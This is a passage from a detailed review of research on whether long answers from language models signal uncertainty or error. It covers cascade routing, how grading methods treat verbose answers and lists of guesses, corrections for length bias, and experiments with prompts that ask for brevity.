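A spread of probability over first tokens can reflect uncertainty about phrasing alone, as with "Paris" and "It's Paris". In the example about sentence length, the probability was split among three kinds of opening: restating the question (0.499), a quotation mark (0.290) and a number (0.211). This split accounts for about 1.5 of the 1.75 bits of entropy. The rest comes in almost equal parts from whether "Average" is capitalized and whether the number is "15" or "9".

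Among the openings with a number, "15" had 84% of the probability, and the correct answer begins with 15. But after restating the question, the model wrote 16.5, although "16" was not among its five most likely openings. The model may well have been unsure of the number. If so, most of that doubt arose at a later token, for which Zhang and colleagues did not publish the probabilities.

Their two other verbose examples support different conclusions. In one, the question was about the size of the previous largest dataset of a certain kind. The reference answer is "3,200 sentences", but Llama-3-8B wrote "13 times larger" inside quotation marks. The quotation mark had a probability of 0.591, and "13" had a probability of 0.359. Both could lead to the same answer, so the model may have been quite certain of a wrong answer and uncertain only about punctuation.

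The remaining question asked for accuracy results. The reference answer is 97.32%, and the model wrote "+7 % relative gain". Its likely openings included "7" and "96", each with a probability of 0.185, and "97", with a probability of 0.028. Those openings lead to different answers, so this example does fit the explanation.

The team published probabilities for six answers. The first-token entropies calculated from them are 1.27, 1.75 and 2.05 bits for the verbose answers and 0.17, 0.18 and 0.49 bits for the concise ones. The groups don't overlap, but all three verbose answers are wrong and all three concise answers are right, so the contrast could reflect correctness more than length.

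A much larger experiment supports entropy at the first token as a sign of error but finds only a weak connection with length. In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) asked three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters 1,000 questions from each of two trivia datasets and told them to answer in as few words as possible. They computed the entropy at the first token with content, skipping spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:". This avoids the problem with quotation marks, though an opening like "Average" would still count as content.

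First-token confidence separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.793 for agreement in meaning among ten extra samples and 0.700 for verbalized confidence. Answers with an uncertain first token tended to be longer, but the correlations between confidence and length were only −0.11 to −0.25, so the two shared at most about 6% of their variance.

Gabriel and Wang then controlled for correctness, because wrong answers tended to be longer and less certain. On one dataset the correlations almost vanished (−0.02 to −0.04). On the other, they were −0.17 and −0.18 for two models and −0.05 for the third. If an uncertain first token were the main cause of long answers, it should predict length among wrong answers alone and among right answers alone. On the first dataset, it barely did. The test may understate the link, however, because very short answers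 vary little in length.

### Handing verbose answers to a stronger model

Zhang and colleagues doubted that a single model could easily be made both concise and correct, so they combined several in what they call Cascade Model Selection. It works as follows:

1. Order the models from weakest to strongest and ask the weakest.
2. Run the verbosity detector on its answer. If the answer is concise, return it.
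3. If the answer is verbose, discard it and ask the next model.
4. If the strongest model's answer is also verbose, return it anyway.

They tried the method on three pairs of models. The table gives the average percentage of verbose answers over the five datasets. The last column, calculated here from the published frequencies, shows what the cascade would achieve if each model's verbosity on a question were independent of the other's.

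| Pair | First model alone | Second model alone | Cascade | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, then GPT-4o | 53.63 | 29.39 | 16.16 | 15.11 |
| Llama-3-8B, then Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.48 | 26.47 | 10.82 | 7.29 |
| Gemma-2-9B, then Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36.65 | 18.24 | 11.61 | 7.46 |

The abstract gives the best-known result incorrectly. It puts the fall for Mistral-7B on Qasper at "63.81% to 16.16%", but the Qasper figure for the cascade is 16.60%. The 16.16% is the average over five datasets, and the matching starting point is 53.63%. (The study prints 74.19% there, the impossible average discussed earlier.)

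Much of the reduction in verbosity is arithmetic, because the cascade returns a verbose answer only when both models give one. It can therefore hardly be verbose more often than either model alone. If two models are each verbose on half the questions, independently of each other, the cascade is verbose on a quarter of them, even if neither model has become more concise or certain.

The gap between the last two columns is more informative. In 13 of the 15 combinations of pair and dataset, the cascade returned verbose answers more often than it would have if the two models' verbosity were unrelated. On NQ30, for example, Gemini 1.5 Pro was verbose on 11.95% of all questions, but on about 31% of the questions it took over from Gemma-2-9B. Different models evidently tend to be verbose on the same questions, possibly because those questions are harder or need longer answers.

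The cascade also reduced the number of surplus tokens that reached the user. On NarrativeQA, Mistral-7B produced 596 surplus tokens, GPT-4o 327 and the cascade 93. The cascade's count excludes the Mistral-7B answers that the system discarded. The cascade took an average of 5.93 seconds per question, compared with 14.86 for GPT-4o alone. On Qasper, where the texts are much shorter, it saved almost no time, taking 1.21 seconds compared with 1.27 for GPT-4o.

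Like the verbosity frequencies, the cascade results did not change with the new detector, so they almost certainly use the old three-token rule. That rule could run in a real system because it needs no reference answer.

### Length as a routing signal

Returning fewer verbose answers helps little if the replacements are no more accurate. Zhang and colleagues examined answer quality in a variant of the cascade designed for routing, which means choosing which model answers each question on a limited budget.

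The published version describes a detector for routing that needs no reference answer to the question at hand. The team calculated the average length of the reference answers to 100 questions from each dataset's training set, then flagged any answer longer than that average.

Two adjustable probabilities control the cost, one for sending a flagged answer to the stronger model and one for sending an unflagged answer. The system is meant to spend its budget on flagged answers first, but the published pseudocode would do the opposite on small budgets, because it sets the probability for unflagged answers to 1 where the accompanying comment implies 0. If the system sends every flagged answer and no others, it is equivalent to the cascade.

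Zhang and colleagues plotted quality against cost for six of the 15 possible combinations of model pair and dataset. In all six, routing by length beat choosing a model at random at the same cost. Routing between Gemma-2-9B and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored higher than either model alone, though on NarrativeQA the scores for this pair all lie between roughly 0.38 and 0.42.

They also compared length with perplexity as ways to choose which answers to replace, using Mistral-7B and GPT-4o on Qasper and NarrativeQA. For perplexity, they ranked Mistral-7B's answers from most to least uncertain and replaced the top 10%, then 20%, and so on. Judging by the area under the curves, length did better than perplexity, which did better than random choice. They don't report numbers for those areas.

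The team's scoring favors routing by length over routing by perplexity. For routing, they switched from recall to F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference). Suppose the reference is "bunny costumes" and the small model writes "They wear bunny costumes". Recall is 1, but precision is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. Replacing the answer with "bunny costumes" raises F1 to 1 without correcting any mistake. A rule that replaces long answers produces many such gains, while a rule based on perplexity has no particular tendency to. The results would be better evidence about errors if the team had also reported recall.

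Perplexity is also a fairly weak baseline. *Language Model Cascades* (2024) found, in experiments with FLAN-T5 models, that a rule trained on token probabilities can do significantly better than simple aggregates of them. *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (2025) instead proposes sending a question to the large model when several small models give answers that differ in meaning. Zhang and colleagues did not compare length with either kind of signal.

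*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) shows that beating random choice is also a weak test. On made-up arithmetic problems, disagreement among a small model's samples seemed to predict its mistakes well, but a rule that only counted the digits and operations in the question did equally well without running any model. On a set of school mathematics problems, the same signal clearly beat an estimate of difficulty and raised accuracy by up to nine points over random routing at equal cost. Without the comparison with difficulty, the two results would have looked alike. Zhang and colleagues made no such comparison, so their length rule may only have picked out hard questions. That could still help a router, but a rule based on the question might work as well with less computation.

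Length does have a clear advantage in cost, because it needs only one answer from the small model. Pishehvar and colleagues calculate that routing is cheaper than always using the large model only if

γ > *k* / (1 − *r*)

where γ is the price of a large-model answer divided by that of a small-model answer, *k* is the number of small-model answers per question, and *r* is the share of questions passed on. Mistral-7B's verbosity on Qasper gives *r* = 0.638. With a single answer per question, the large model has to cost at least 2.8 times as much as the small one. With ten samples, it has to cost 27.6 times as much. At the prices Zhang and colleagues list for input, which makes up nearly all of the text, GPT-4o cost about 29 times as much as Mistral-7B. Routing by length would therefore cut the bill by about a third, while taking ten samples at full price would use up almost the entire saving.

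### What a length warning depends on

The routing experiment appears to be the first to use answer length alone to decide which language model answers to distrust. Earlier work had used length as one clue among several. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained a classifier to predict when a question-answering model was wrong. Its seven inputs were the length of the passage, the length of the predicted answer and the model's five highest probabilities. With this classifier, the system could answer 56% of questions at 80% accuracy, compared with 48% when it relied on the model's top probability alone. This comparison does not isolate the effect of answer length. The model also selected its answers from a passage, so a long answer was a long excerpt and could not contain padding.

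The warning that Zhang and colleagues tested works only if the user asked for a brief answer. Otherwise, much of the length may be the routine padding that *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* found in replies to simple requests.

The user also has to know how long a normal answer would be. Zhang and colleagues could calculate this from 100 similar questions with reference answers, which someone typing a single question into a chatbot does not have. Even with those answers, the average is a crude cut-off. If typical reference answers have one, one and three words, the average is 1.67, and the rule flags every correct three-word answer. A higher cut-off would avoid some of these false alarms, but it would miss wrong answers that are only a word or two too long, and most of the verbose answers in the Penn State data are too long by only that much.

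## How scoring methods treat long answers and lists of guesses

The accuracy gap between verbose and concise answers depends partly on the grader. One grader may give a list of guesses full marks while another gives it none, and some graders fail a correct answer just for being a full sentence.

### Four answers to one question

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, an OpenAI test of 4,326 short factual questions. The paper illustrates the grading with the question of which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The reference answer is Wout Weghorst. The table shows how four graders would treat four possible answers. Exact match gives 1 to an answer identical to the reference and 0 to anything else. The judge is a language model that follows SimpleQA's written instructions.

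| Answer | Recall | F1 | Exact match | SimpleQA judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wout Weghorst | 1 | 1 | 1 | correct |
| Virgil van Dijk | 0 | 0 | 0 | incorrect |
| Virgil van Dijk, Wout Weghorst or Memphis Depay | 1 | 0.40 | 0 | incorrect |
| I don't know | 0 | 0 | 0 | not attempted |

The list has a recall of 1, and adding names can raise a model's recall but never lower it. F1 also takes precision into account. Two of the list's eight words are in the reference, so its precision is 0.25 and its F1 is 2 × 0.25 × 1 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.40. A model can still get a higher F1 on average by listing names than by choosing one. If it gives the three players equal probability, naming one of them earns an average F1 of 0.33, while listing all three earns at least 0.40 no matter who scored.

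F1 and exact match also lower the score of long answers that are right. Wei and colleagues give "Wout Weghorst scored at 83' and 90+11' in that game" as an example of a correct answer. Its recall is 1, but its exact match score is 0 and its F1 is 0.33, which is lower than the list's. If an answer of *n* words contains all *r* words of the reference, then

F1 = 2*r* / (*n* + *r*)

Researchers often count an answer as correct if its F1 score reaches a cut-off, such as 0.3 or 0.5. With a two-word reference, a correct answer fails the 0.5 cut-off if it has more than six words and the 0.3 cut-off if it has more than eleven.

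### Judges with different instructions

A model judge can recognize a right answer in a long sentence, but how it grades a list of guesses depends on its instructions. Under SimpleQA's original instructions, an answer is incorrect if any part of it contradicts the reference answer, even if that part is hedged. For example, if the reference answer is Wout Weghorst, "Wout Weghorst and I think van Dijk scored, but I am not totally sure" is incorrect.

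*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), Google's revised version of the test, changed this rule. Its judge accepts an answer that mentions several candidates if it eventually commits to the right one. An answer that never commits is graded "not attempted", so a model gains nothing by listing guesses. The judge in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instead accepts any answer that "matches, implies or covers" the reference, and a list could pass as covering it. Knowing that a language model graded the answers is therefore not enough to tell whether a study rewards listing guesses.

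Long answers can also lead a judge to grade inconsistently. Haas and colleagues ran the original judge ten times on each response and read the responses whose grades varied most. These included correct answers with added information and soft refusals that talked around the question. They then instructed the judge to consider only the part that answers the question, so a long answer can count as correct even if some of its extra details are false.

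Graders often mark vague answers as neither right nor wrong. For example, both versions of SimpleQA treat "more than 50k" as not attempted when the reference answer is 120,000. To calculate AUROC, researchers have to count these answers as wrong or exclude them, and their choice can affect how well length seems to predict errors.

### Random errors and errors that depend on length

Every grader makes mistakes, and Santilli and colleagues show in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that the effect of these mistakes on AUROC depends on whether they are related to the uncertainty score being tested.

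Researchers have only the grader's labels from which to calculate AUROC. Let *a* be the share of answers graded right that really are right, and *b* the share of answers graded wrong that really are wrong. If the grader's mistakes have nothing to do with the uncertainty score, the derivation by Santilli and colleagues simplifies to

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (*a* + *b* − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

When *a* and *b* are both 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.75 is measured as 0.70, and a true AUROC of 0.60 is measured as 0.58. Both values move towards 0.5, but the better score still ranks higher. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, derive a similar formula for labels that flip at random.

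The result is different if the grader's mistakes depend on length. Suppose a model gives 50 short and 50 long answers, and 30 of each are right. Length says nothing about correctness, so its true AUROC is 0.5. Now suppose the grader wrongly fails 10 of the 30 long answers that are right:

| | Graded right | Graded wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 30 | 20 |
| Long answers | 20 | 30 |

Long answers now make up 60% of those graded wrong and 40% of those graded right, which gives length an AUROC of 0.60. Length appears to predict wrong answers only because of the grader's errors. Testing more answers would not correct this, because the errors always go in the same direction.

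Any uncertainty score that rises with length gets the same undeserved boost. The clearest case is sequence probability, the probability a model assigns to its whole answer:

*p*(answer | question) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_L

The sequence probability is the product of *L* token probabilities, each at most 1, so it cannot rise as the text grows. If each token has a probability of 0.9, the sequence probability is 0.73 for 3 tokens, 0.35 for 10 and 0.04 for 30, even though the model was equally sure of every token. If a grader marks long answers wrong, its results will then appear to confirm that the longest answer is the least certain.

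### How length performs under different graders

To see whether this happens in practice, Santilli and colleagues tested 8 uncertainty methods with 7 graders on 4 datasets and 4 models of about 7 billion parameters. They told the models to answer in "a single brief but complete sentence". They also had four people check each of 450 answers from one model, Qwen2.5-7B.

A large language model acting as judge and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether two texts are consistent, matched human judgments best. Recall came next when an answer had to contain every word of the reference to pass. F1 and similar measures of word overlap matched human judgments poorly at the usual cut-offs, and the best cut-off varied between datasets.

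The ranking of the uncertainty methods depended on the grader. Santilli and colleagues included plain answer length as a baseline. It looked competitive under most word-overlap graders but came last under the two model-based ones, which suggests that much of its apparent success came from the graders.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) also finds that word overlap distorts results, but its figures for length are more favorable. It tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three question sets and graded their answers with both ROUGE-L (a word-overlap grader based on F1) and GPT-4o mini. In one comparison, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 under ROUGE-L and 0.584 under GPT-4o mini. The paper also repeated sentences in Mistral's answers without changing their content. On one dataset, four repetitions raised the AUROC measured with ROUGE-L from 0.852 to 0.964.

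Yet length still worked moderately well when the judge scored the answers. When the prompt included five examples of the expected answer format, the length of a single answer had an average AUROC of 0.671 for Llama and 0.693 for Mistral. For Mistral, this was better than perplexity (0.635) but worse than semantic entropy (0.732), Farquhar and colleagues' measure of disagreement in meaning.

The prompts may explain part of the disagreement. If a model has to write a complete sentence, even a confident answer is several words long, and its length depends largely on how the question is phrased. When the examples show short answers, extra words are more unusual and may be a better sign of uncertainty. How refusals are scored could also matter. *The Illusion of Progress* counts them as errors, and a refusal that explains what the model could not find may run to several sentences. This would make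 length seem to predict false answers better than it does.

Other studies also find some signal in answer length. Ielanskyi and colleagues compared 14 methods and averaged the results over several model judges. Length ranked among the top three methods in 31% of their comparisons, and in 56% when they picked the grader most favorable to it. They recommend averaging over judges because using four roughly halves the spread of the estimates. In *Pinocchio* (2026), response length had an AUROC of only 0.566.

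Some experiments avoid the problem by not grading answers. *VLM-UQBench* (2026) tests whether uncertainty scores can distinguish questions with a known source of uncertainty from clean ones. When the image was the source, answer length alone had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.87 on three models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 0.67 to 0.77 for semantic entropy. The labels describe the question, so a grader's bias against long answers cannot have produced this result. The result does not show that the longer answers were wrong, and some may have been refusals.

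### Which Penn State results depend on the grader

The Penn State finding that verbose answers are less accurate would be doubtful if it rested on F1. Suppose every answer is right, the concise ones match a two-word reference exactly, and the verbose ones add three words to it. The concise answers would get an F1 of 1 and the verbose ones 0.57, a gap of 43 points. With recall, both would score 1.

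Zhang and colleagues chose recall for this reason, and it was a cautious choice. Recall tends to favor verbose answers, because every extra word is another chance to match the reference, but verbose answers still scored lower.

Recall can still be unfair to verbose answers because it gives no credit for a correct answer in different words, such as "rabbit suits" for "bunny costumes". If verbose answers paraphrase more often than concise ones, part of the gap in their scores is a grading error. Regrading the same answers with a model judge that rejects lists that don't commit to one answer would test this.

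The bias cannot affect the figures for how often answers were verbose, or the finding that uncertainty rises with length, because neither requires a grader. It could affect the routing results most, because Zhang and colleagues scored them with F1. Grading probably doesn't explain why the radiology study found almost no link between length and correctness, because its questions were multiple choice.

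### Removing length from uncertainty scores

Even with a better grader, an uncertainty score can still depend on the length of the answer. Dividing by the number of tokens, as perplexity in effect does, may not remove this dependence. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, measured it in translations, news summaries and solutions to school mathematics problems. Uncertainty based on sequence probability rose with length, as expected. Perplexity and average token entropy tended to fall, so they overcorrect and make long texts look too certain.

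Their remedy is to fit a straight line that predicts uncertainty from length, then subtract the prediction:

corrected score = *u* − (α × length + β)

Here *u* is the original score, and α and β are the slope and intercept of the fitted line. Suppose the line predicts 0.3 for a 10-token answer and 0.7 for a 30-token answer. A 10-token answer that scores 0.5 is 0.2 above the line, while a 30-token answer that scores 0.6 is 0.1 below it. Since a higher score means less certainty, the correction makes the short answer the less certain of the two, even though the long answer had the higher original score.

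This works if length is unrelated to quality, which was largely true of the translations but not of the mathematics problems, where longer solutions were more often wrong. For such cases, Vashurin and colleagues fit another line that predicts quality from length and use it to restore the part of the trend that reflects quality. This requires some examples with known quality.

They measured the correction's benefit by discarding the most uncertain outputs and checking how much the average quality of the rest improved, on a scale where 0 is random choice and 1 is perfect. On one measure of translation quality, the correction raised the score for sequence probability by 0.09 and for perplexity by 0.05. On the mathematics problems, it raised the score for perplexity by 0.09 but did not improve the score for sequence probability. In most tests, it barely helped a method based on the similarity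 of repeated answers, probably because that method already depended little on length.

The simple version of the correction subtracts a line fitted to the models' answers, which could remove the verbosity compensation under study. If unsure models really do write more, some of the slope between length and uncertainty is genuine, and the correction would remove that part too. The version that restores the quality trend is safer, but it needs correctness labels, and a grader that marks long answers wrong would bias those labels.

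Researchers can also compare answers only with others of similar length. *UMAS* (2026), a study of systems in which several language models work together, sorted outputs into four groups by length and calculated AUROC within each group. This lowered the AUROC for length alone from 0.663 to 0.560, which is still above 0.5, possibly because lengths varied within each group. *VLM-UQBench* is stricter, comparing only answers of identical length. These controls test whether another score adds information beyond length, but not whether length itself is a useful warning.

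### When a list is an honest answer

A list of guesses can be an honest way to express uncertainty. If a model cannot tell which of three players scored, naming all three gives the user more information than "I don't know" and is less misleading than a confident guess. But the user also needs to know how likely the list is to contain the right answer.

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for producing such lists. In a simple version, a researcher would:

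1. Choose an acceptable error rate α, such as 10%.
2. Take *n* questions with known answers, sample the model many times on each, and rank its different answers by how often they occur.
3. Record the rank of the right answer for each question.
4. Sort these ranks from lowest to highest and take the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. List that many of the model's top answers to each new question.

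With 99 questions and an error rate α of 10%, the position is 90. If the 90th rank is 3, a list of the top three answers to a new question has at least a 90% chance of containing the right one. In symbols, with *Y* as the right answer and *C* as the list, *P*(*Y* ∈ *C*) ≥ 1 − α. This holds only if the new question comes from the same source as the 99. The chance is also an average over questions, so it can be much lower for a hard question and higher for an easy one.

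If the right answer never appears among the samples for 10 or more of the 99 questions, the method can reach 90% only by allowing every possible answer. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) point out in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* that allowing every answer is equivalent to saying "I don't know".

A fixed list of three answers includes unnecessary guesses when the model is nearly certain. The researcher can instead add answers until they account for a set share of the samples, using the questions with known answers to choose it. With a share of 80%, the list has one answer if nine out of ten samples agree, and two if the samples split five, three and two. A user can then judge the model's uncertainty from the length of the list.

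Jiang and colleagues apply the same idea to vague answers. In their example, a model answers "What is the largest US city?" with Los Angeles in some samples and New York or Chicago in others. Their system groups the samples by meaning and builds larger and larger sets of answers. A language model then describes each set with a less specific claim, such as "a coastal city" for Los Angeles and New York. Finally, the system uses questions with known answers to choose how vague the claims must be to keep errors below a chosen limit. With this method, a model of 7 billion parameters was more factual than GPT-4o on a difficult question set, but its answers were less specific.

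A claim's wording does not always match the set of answers it is meant to cover. One of the researchers checked 53 of these claims by marking which of the sampled answers each one allowed. Of the marked answers, 81% belonged to the intended set, and the researcher marked 91% of the answers in that set.

"Pig, donkey, rabbit" looks like one of these lists, but it came with no stated chance of being right, and the user could easily read it as a claim that the teenagers wore all three costumes. Recall measures only how often such lists contain the right answer, so to find out whether the lists are useful, researchers would also have to report how many entries they have.

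## What happens when models are made to answer briefly

Hard questions can produce both long answers and mistakes, so researchers can only show that length itself causes errors by changing the length while keeping the questions the same. Zhang and colleagues' truncation test did this, but it could only remove words. Telling the model to be brief is a better test because the model then writes a new answer, which may be better or worse than the long one.

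### An experiment with word limits

Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, first tested 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,485 problems from five datasets: GSM8K (school mathematics), BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), ARC-Easy (school science), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and MMLU-STEM (the science and mathematics part of MMLU). The last three are multiple-choice tests.

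On 115 of the problems, small models did better on average than large ones. Hakim gave those 115 problems to three small models and four large ones, using three prompts:

- The control prompt is the one from the survey. For most datasets, it is just the question followed by "Answer:" or "Solution:".
- The brief prompt asks for a solution in under 50 words (GSM8K), an answer in ten words or fewer (BoolQ), or a letter and one sentence of explanation (the multiple-choice tests).
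- The direct prompt asks for the final answer alone.

The limits were only instructions, and nothing cut off a response that broke them. The small models' accuracy in the last two columns follows from the published gaps:

| | Control | Brief | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large models, accuracy | 40.2% | 66.5% | 61.7% |
| Small models, accuracy | 84.4% | 81.3% | 69.5% |
| Gap in favor of small models | 44.2 points | 14.8 points | 7.8 points |
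| Large models, median length | 197 tokens | 78 tokens | 57 tokens |

Hakim concludes that large models "overthink" these problems and that their wordiness leads them to make mistakes. The brief prompt shortened the small models' responses by only about 15% and hardly changed their accuracy.

These models do not write a separate reasoning trace, so each response contains both the reasoning and the answer, and the word limit shortened both. Some of the reasoning was evidently useful, because both groups did worse with the direct prompt than with the brief one. Even if the improvement is real, it may come more from shorter reasoning than from shorter answers.

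### Regression to the mean

Hakim chose the 115 problems because large models had done badly on them. Results chosen for being unusually bad tend to improve when someone measures them again, even if nothing has been done to help. This is called regression to the mean.

Suppose a model can never solve 100 of 1,000 problems. On each of the other 900 it has a 90% chance, depending on how the prompt happens to be worded. With the first prompt, it solves 810 problems and fails 190. A researcher then tries a new wording that is no better or worse on average:

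| | First prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The 190 problems it failed at first | 0 correct | 81 correct (43%) |
| The 810 problems it solved at first | 810 correct | 729 correct (90%) |
| All 1,000 problems | 810 correct | 810 correct |

A researcher who retests only the 190 failures sees accuracy rise from 0% to 43% and may credit the new prompt, but this test leaves out the 81 problems that the model previously answered correctly and now gets wrong.

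A control condition normally shows the same rebound as the treatment, which keeps the rebound from being mistaken for a treatment effect. Hakim's control cannot do this because it repeats the prompt used to select the problems. The models always chose the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same answers, including the same mistakes. The brief prompt was new, so any rebound would appear there and look like a benefit of brevity.

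Both groups' accuracy moved in the direction that regression to the mean predicts. On problems that Hakim labels normal, large models averaged 78.7% and small ones 68.2%. With the brief prompt, the large models' accuracy rose towards their usual level and the small models' accuracy fell slightly towards theirs. The improvement is statistically significant (p < 0.0001), but this does not rule out regression, which biases the results in one direction however much data is collected.

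The reversals in the paper's title don't rule out bad luck as the reason large models first trailed small ones. With the brief prompt, large models overtook small ones by 7.7 points on GSM8K and 15.9 points on MMLU-STEM. If large models are usually better at such problems, they should lead again without the bad luck. The samples are also tiny, with 11 problems from MMLU-STEM and 13 from GSM8K, where a single problem is worth 7.7 points.

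Hakim acknowledges a second round of selection, in which the four large models were chosen partly because they showed the effect strongly. Hakim therefore describes the two-thirds reduction in the gap as an upper bound, but this caveat does not account for the choice of problems.

The published results can't show how much of the 26.3-point improvement is regression to the mean. Testing a reworded prompt without a length limit, or the brief prompt on all 1,485 problems, would give an estimate.

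### Whether the program could read the answer

On the multiple-choice tests, the brief prompt asks for a letter as well as a short answer, while the control prompt never asks for a letter. A program then marks the response wrong unless it finds a phrase such as "The answer is (A)" or a lone letter in the last sentence. A model could therefore fail with the control prompt because it explained the right option without naming its letter, but pass with the brief one.

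The results for the five datasets fit this explanation quite well. A negative gap means that large models did better:

| Dataset | Problems | Control prompt says how to answer | Gap, control | Gap, brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 28 | no | 71.4 | 18.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 29 | no | 56.0 | 21.6 |
| MMLU-STEM | 11 | no | 27.3 | −15.9 |
| GSM8K | 13 | no | 13.1 | −7.7 |
| BoolQ | 34 | yes ("Yes" or "No") | 23.5 | 24.3 |

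The gap did not shrink on BoolQ, the only dataset whose control prompt already specified the form of the answer. Hakim argues that elaboration helps with questions about a passage because the model must combine several sentences. But BoolQ is also the only dataset where responses were significantly longer for the selected problems than for normal ones (121 tokens compared with 104). If excess length caused the failures, a word limit should have helped there.

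Hakim checked 200 randomly sampled responses and found that the program had read 98.5% of them correctly. That is reassuring for the survey as a whole but less so for the 115 problems, because choosing problems that models "failed" also selects for misread answers. A 1.5% error rate means about 22 misread responses per model, which would lower accuracy on the 115 problems by 19 points if they all fell there. Misreading is unlikely to be that concentrated, but it could still account for part of the improvement.

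### Short answers to unselected questions

In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) used the same five datasets but did not select problems that models had failed. They gave 11,465 questions to each of eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. As a baseline, they asked for step-by-step reasoning in full sentences. In increasingly strict prompts, they asked for a telegraphic style, keywords, nouns and numbers only, and finally just the answer.

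On the yes/no and multiple-choice questions, accuracy mostly held steady as the responses got shorter. It did not increase sharply as it had in Hakim's experiment, which suggests that Hakim's selection of problems contributed a good deal to that increase. But the two studies used different models and instructions, so this is not a direct replication.

Some large improvements may partly reflect answers becoming easier to extract. Google's Gemma-4-E4B gained 35.3 points on MMLU-STEM when told to write telegraphically, but the share of its responses from which the program could extract an answer also rose, from 49% to 88%. Adeyemi and colleagues therefore count an improvement as real only if the program could extract an answer from at least 95% of the unrestricted responses.

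They also ran the experiment in the other direction, removing articles, prepositions and similar words from the questions. This made the questions harder to understand, and accuracy fell. Claude Haiku 4.5's answers grew by 9.9 tokens on average and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 12.9, while the length of GPT-4o's hardly changed. GPT-5.4 added 18.0 tokens, but most of its output is hidden reasoning.

In this experiment, damaging the questions made responses both longer and less accurate, so neither change necessarily caused the other. The result is close to what verbosity compensation predicts, since the models wrote more when they had less information. But Adeyemi and colleagues did not measure uncertainty, and a model might also use the extra tokens to work out what the garbled question means.

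### Short answers to questions with false premises

Giskard, a company that tests AI systems, found that asking for short answers can make models less reliable. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which gave 17 non-reasoning models questions based on satirical articles and misleading posts in English, French and Spanish. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the party Rassemblement National won the elections. No country had such a plan, but one model named Italy and invented a secret agreement between the French and Italian governments.

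Each model answered about 430 questions in a neutral condition and 446 with a prompt that asked for brevity. In the neutral condition, the model had either no system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives a model) or one that told it to answer the user's questions. The brevity prompts asked for an answer that was "concise", "brief", "short" or "in a few words", or used a close variant. Using several wordings of each kind makes it less likely that one odd phrase produced the result.

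Three language models judged each response by majority vote. Eleven of the 17 models tested, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mistral Large, did significantly worse with the short prompts, by up to 20%. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B were among the six that showed no significant change, although a drop of a few points could go undetected with samples of this size.

The published comparison of short and neutral prompts covers only the satirical questions. It shows that models accept a false story more often when asked to be brief, but not that they make more mistakes on ordinary factual questions. It therefore supports only part of the headline finding that brevity increases "hallucination".

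*Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025), Giskard's own account of the results, suggests that a good rebuttal takes a longer answer because the model has to point out the false premise, explain the mistake and give the correct information. A model that has to be brief must choose between a short, made-up answer and an unhelpful refusal.

The scoring rules make this explanation less convincing. When a question refers to a made-up event, the judges accept an answer saying that the event never happened or that the model doesn't know of it. The seven-word answer "No country has announced such a plan" would pass. Another possible explanation is that "answer in a few words" makes a model more likely to give the kind of answer the question calls for, in this case the name of a country. Giskard did not test either explanation, but adding "or say if the question is mistaken"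 to the short prompt could be one way to do so.

### Whether the two findings conflict

Hakim and Giskard got opposite results, but on different tasks. Every problem in Hakim's experiment has a right answer, which on the multiple-choice tests is a single letter, so a longer response can only help by improving the working. No country is a correct answer to Giskard's question about France, so the model has to reject the question. The same instruction to be brief could help a model stop once it has solved a mathematics problem and also discourage it from challenging a false premise.

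Giskard's finding that brevity can do harm is better supported than the finding that brevity raises accuracy by 26 points. Giskard did not limit its test to questions that models had failed with the neutral prompt, so regression to the mean does not explain its result.

Both experiments mostly used models from 2024 and early 2025. Later models still struggle with false premises. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025), which added models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, found that reasoning models were no better than others at resisting misleading questions. It does not repeat the comparison between short and neutral prompts, so it doesn't show whether brevity still makes the problem worse.

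In a more recent case, from April 2026, Anthropic told its programming assistant, Claude Code, to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more, and to write at most 25 words between actions. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, weeks of internal testing showed no harm. A broader set of tests later found a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction after four days. Text between actions can be part of how a model works through a task, so this was again partly a limit on reasoning.

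### What the surplus text contains

Whether a shorter answer loses anything depends on what the extra words contained. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, the study of 12 models on five datasets, also examined the content of their overlong answers. On questions about tweets, the reference answers averaged 4 tokens, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers averaged 12.7 and those of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini averaged 1,671.7.

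Two of the researchers then marked up 500 responses from ten of the models, assigning each stretch of text to one of six categories:

| Category | Share of the text |
|---|---|
| Minimal answer | about 42% |
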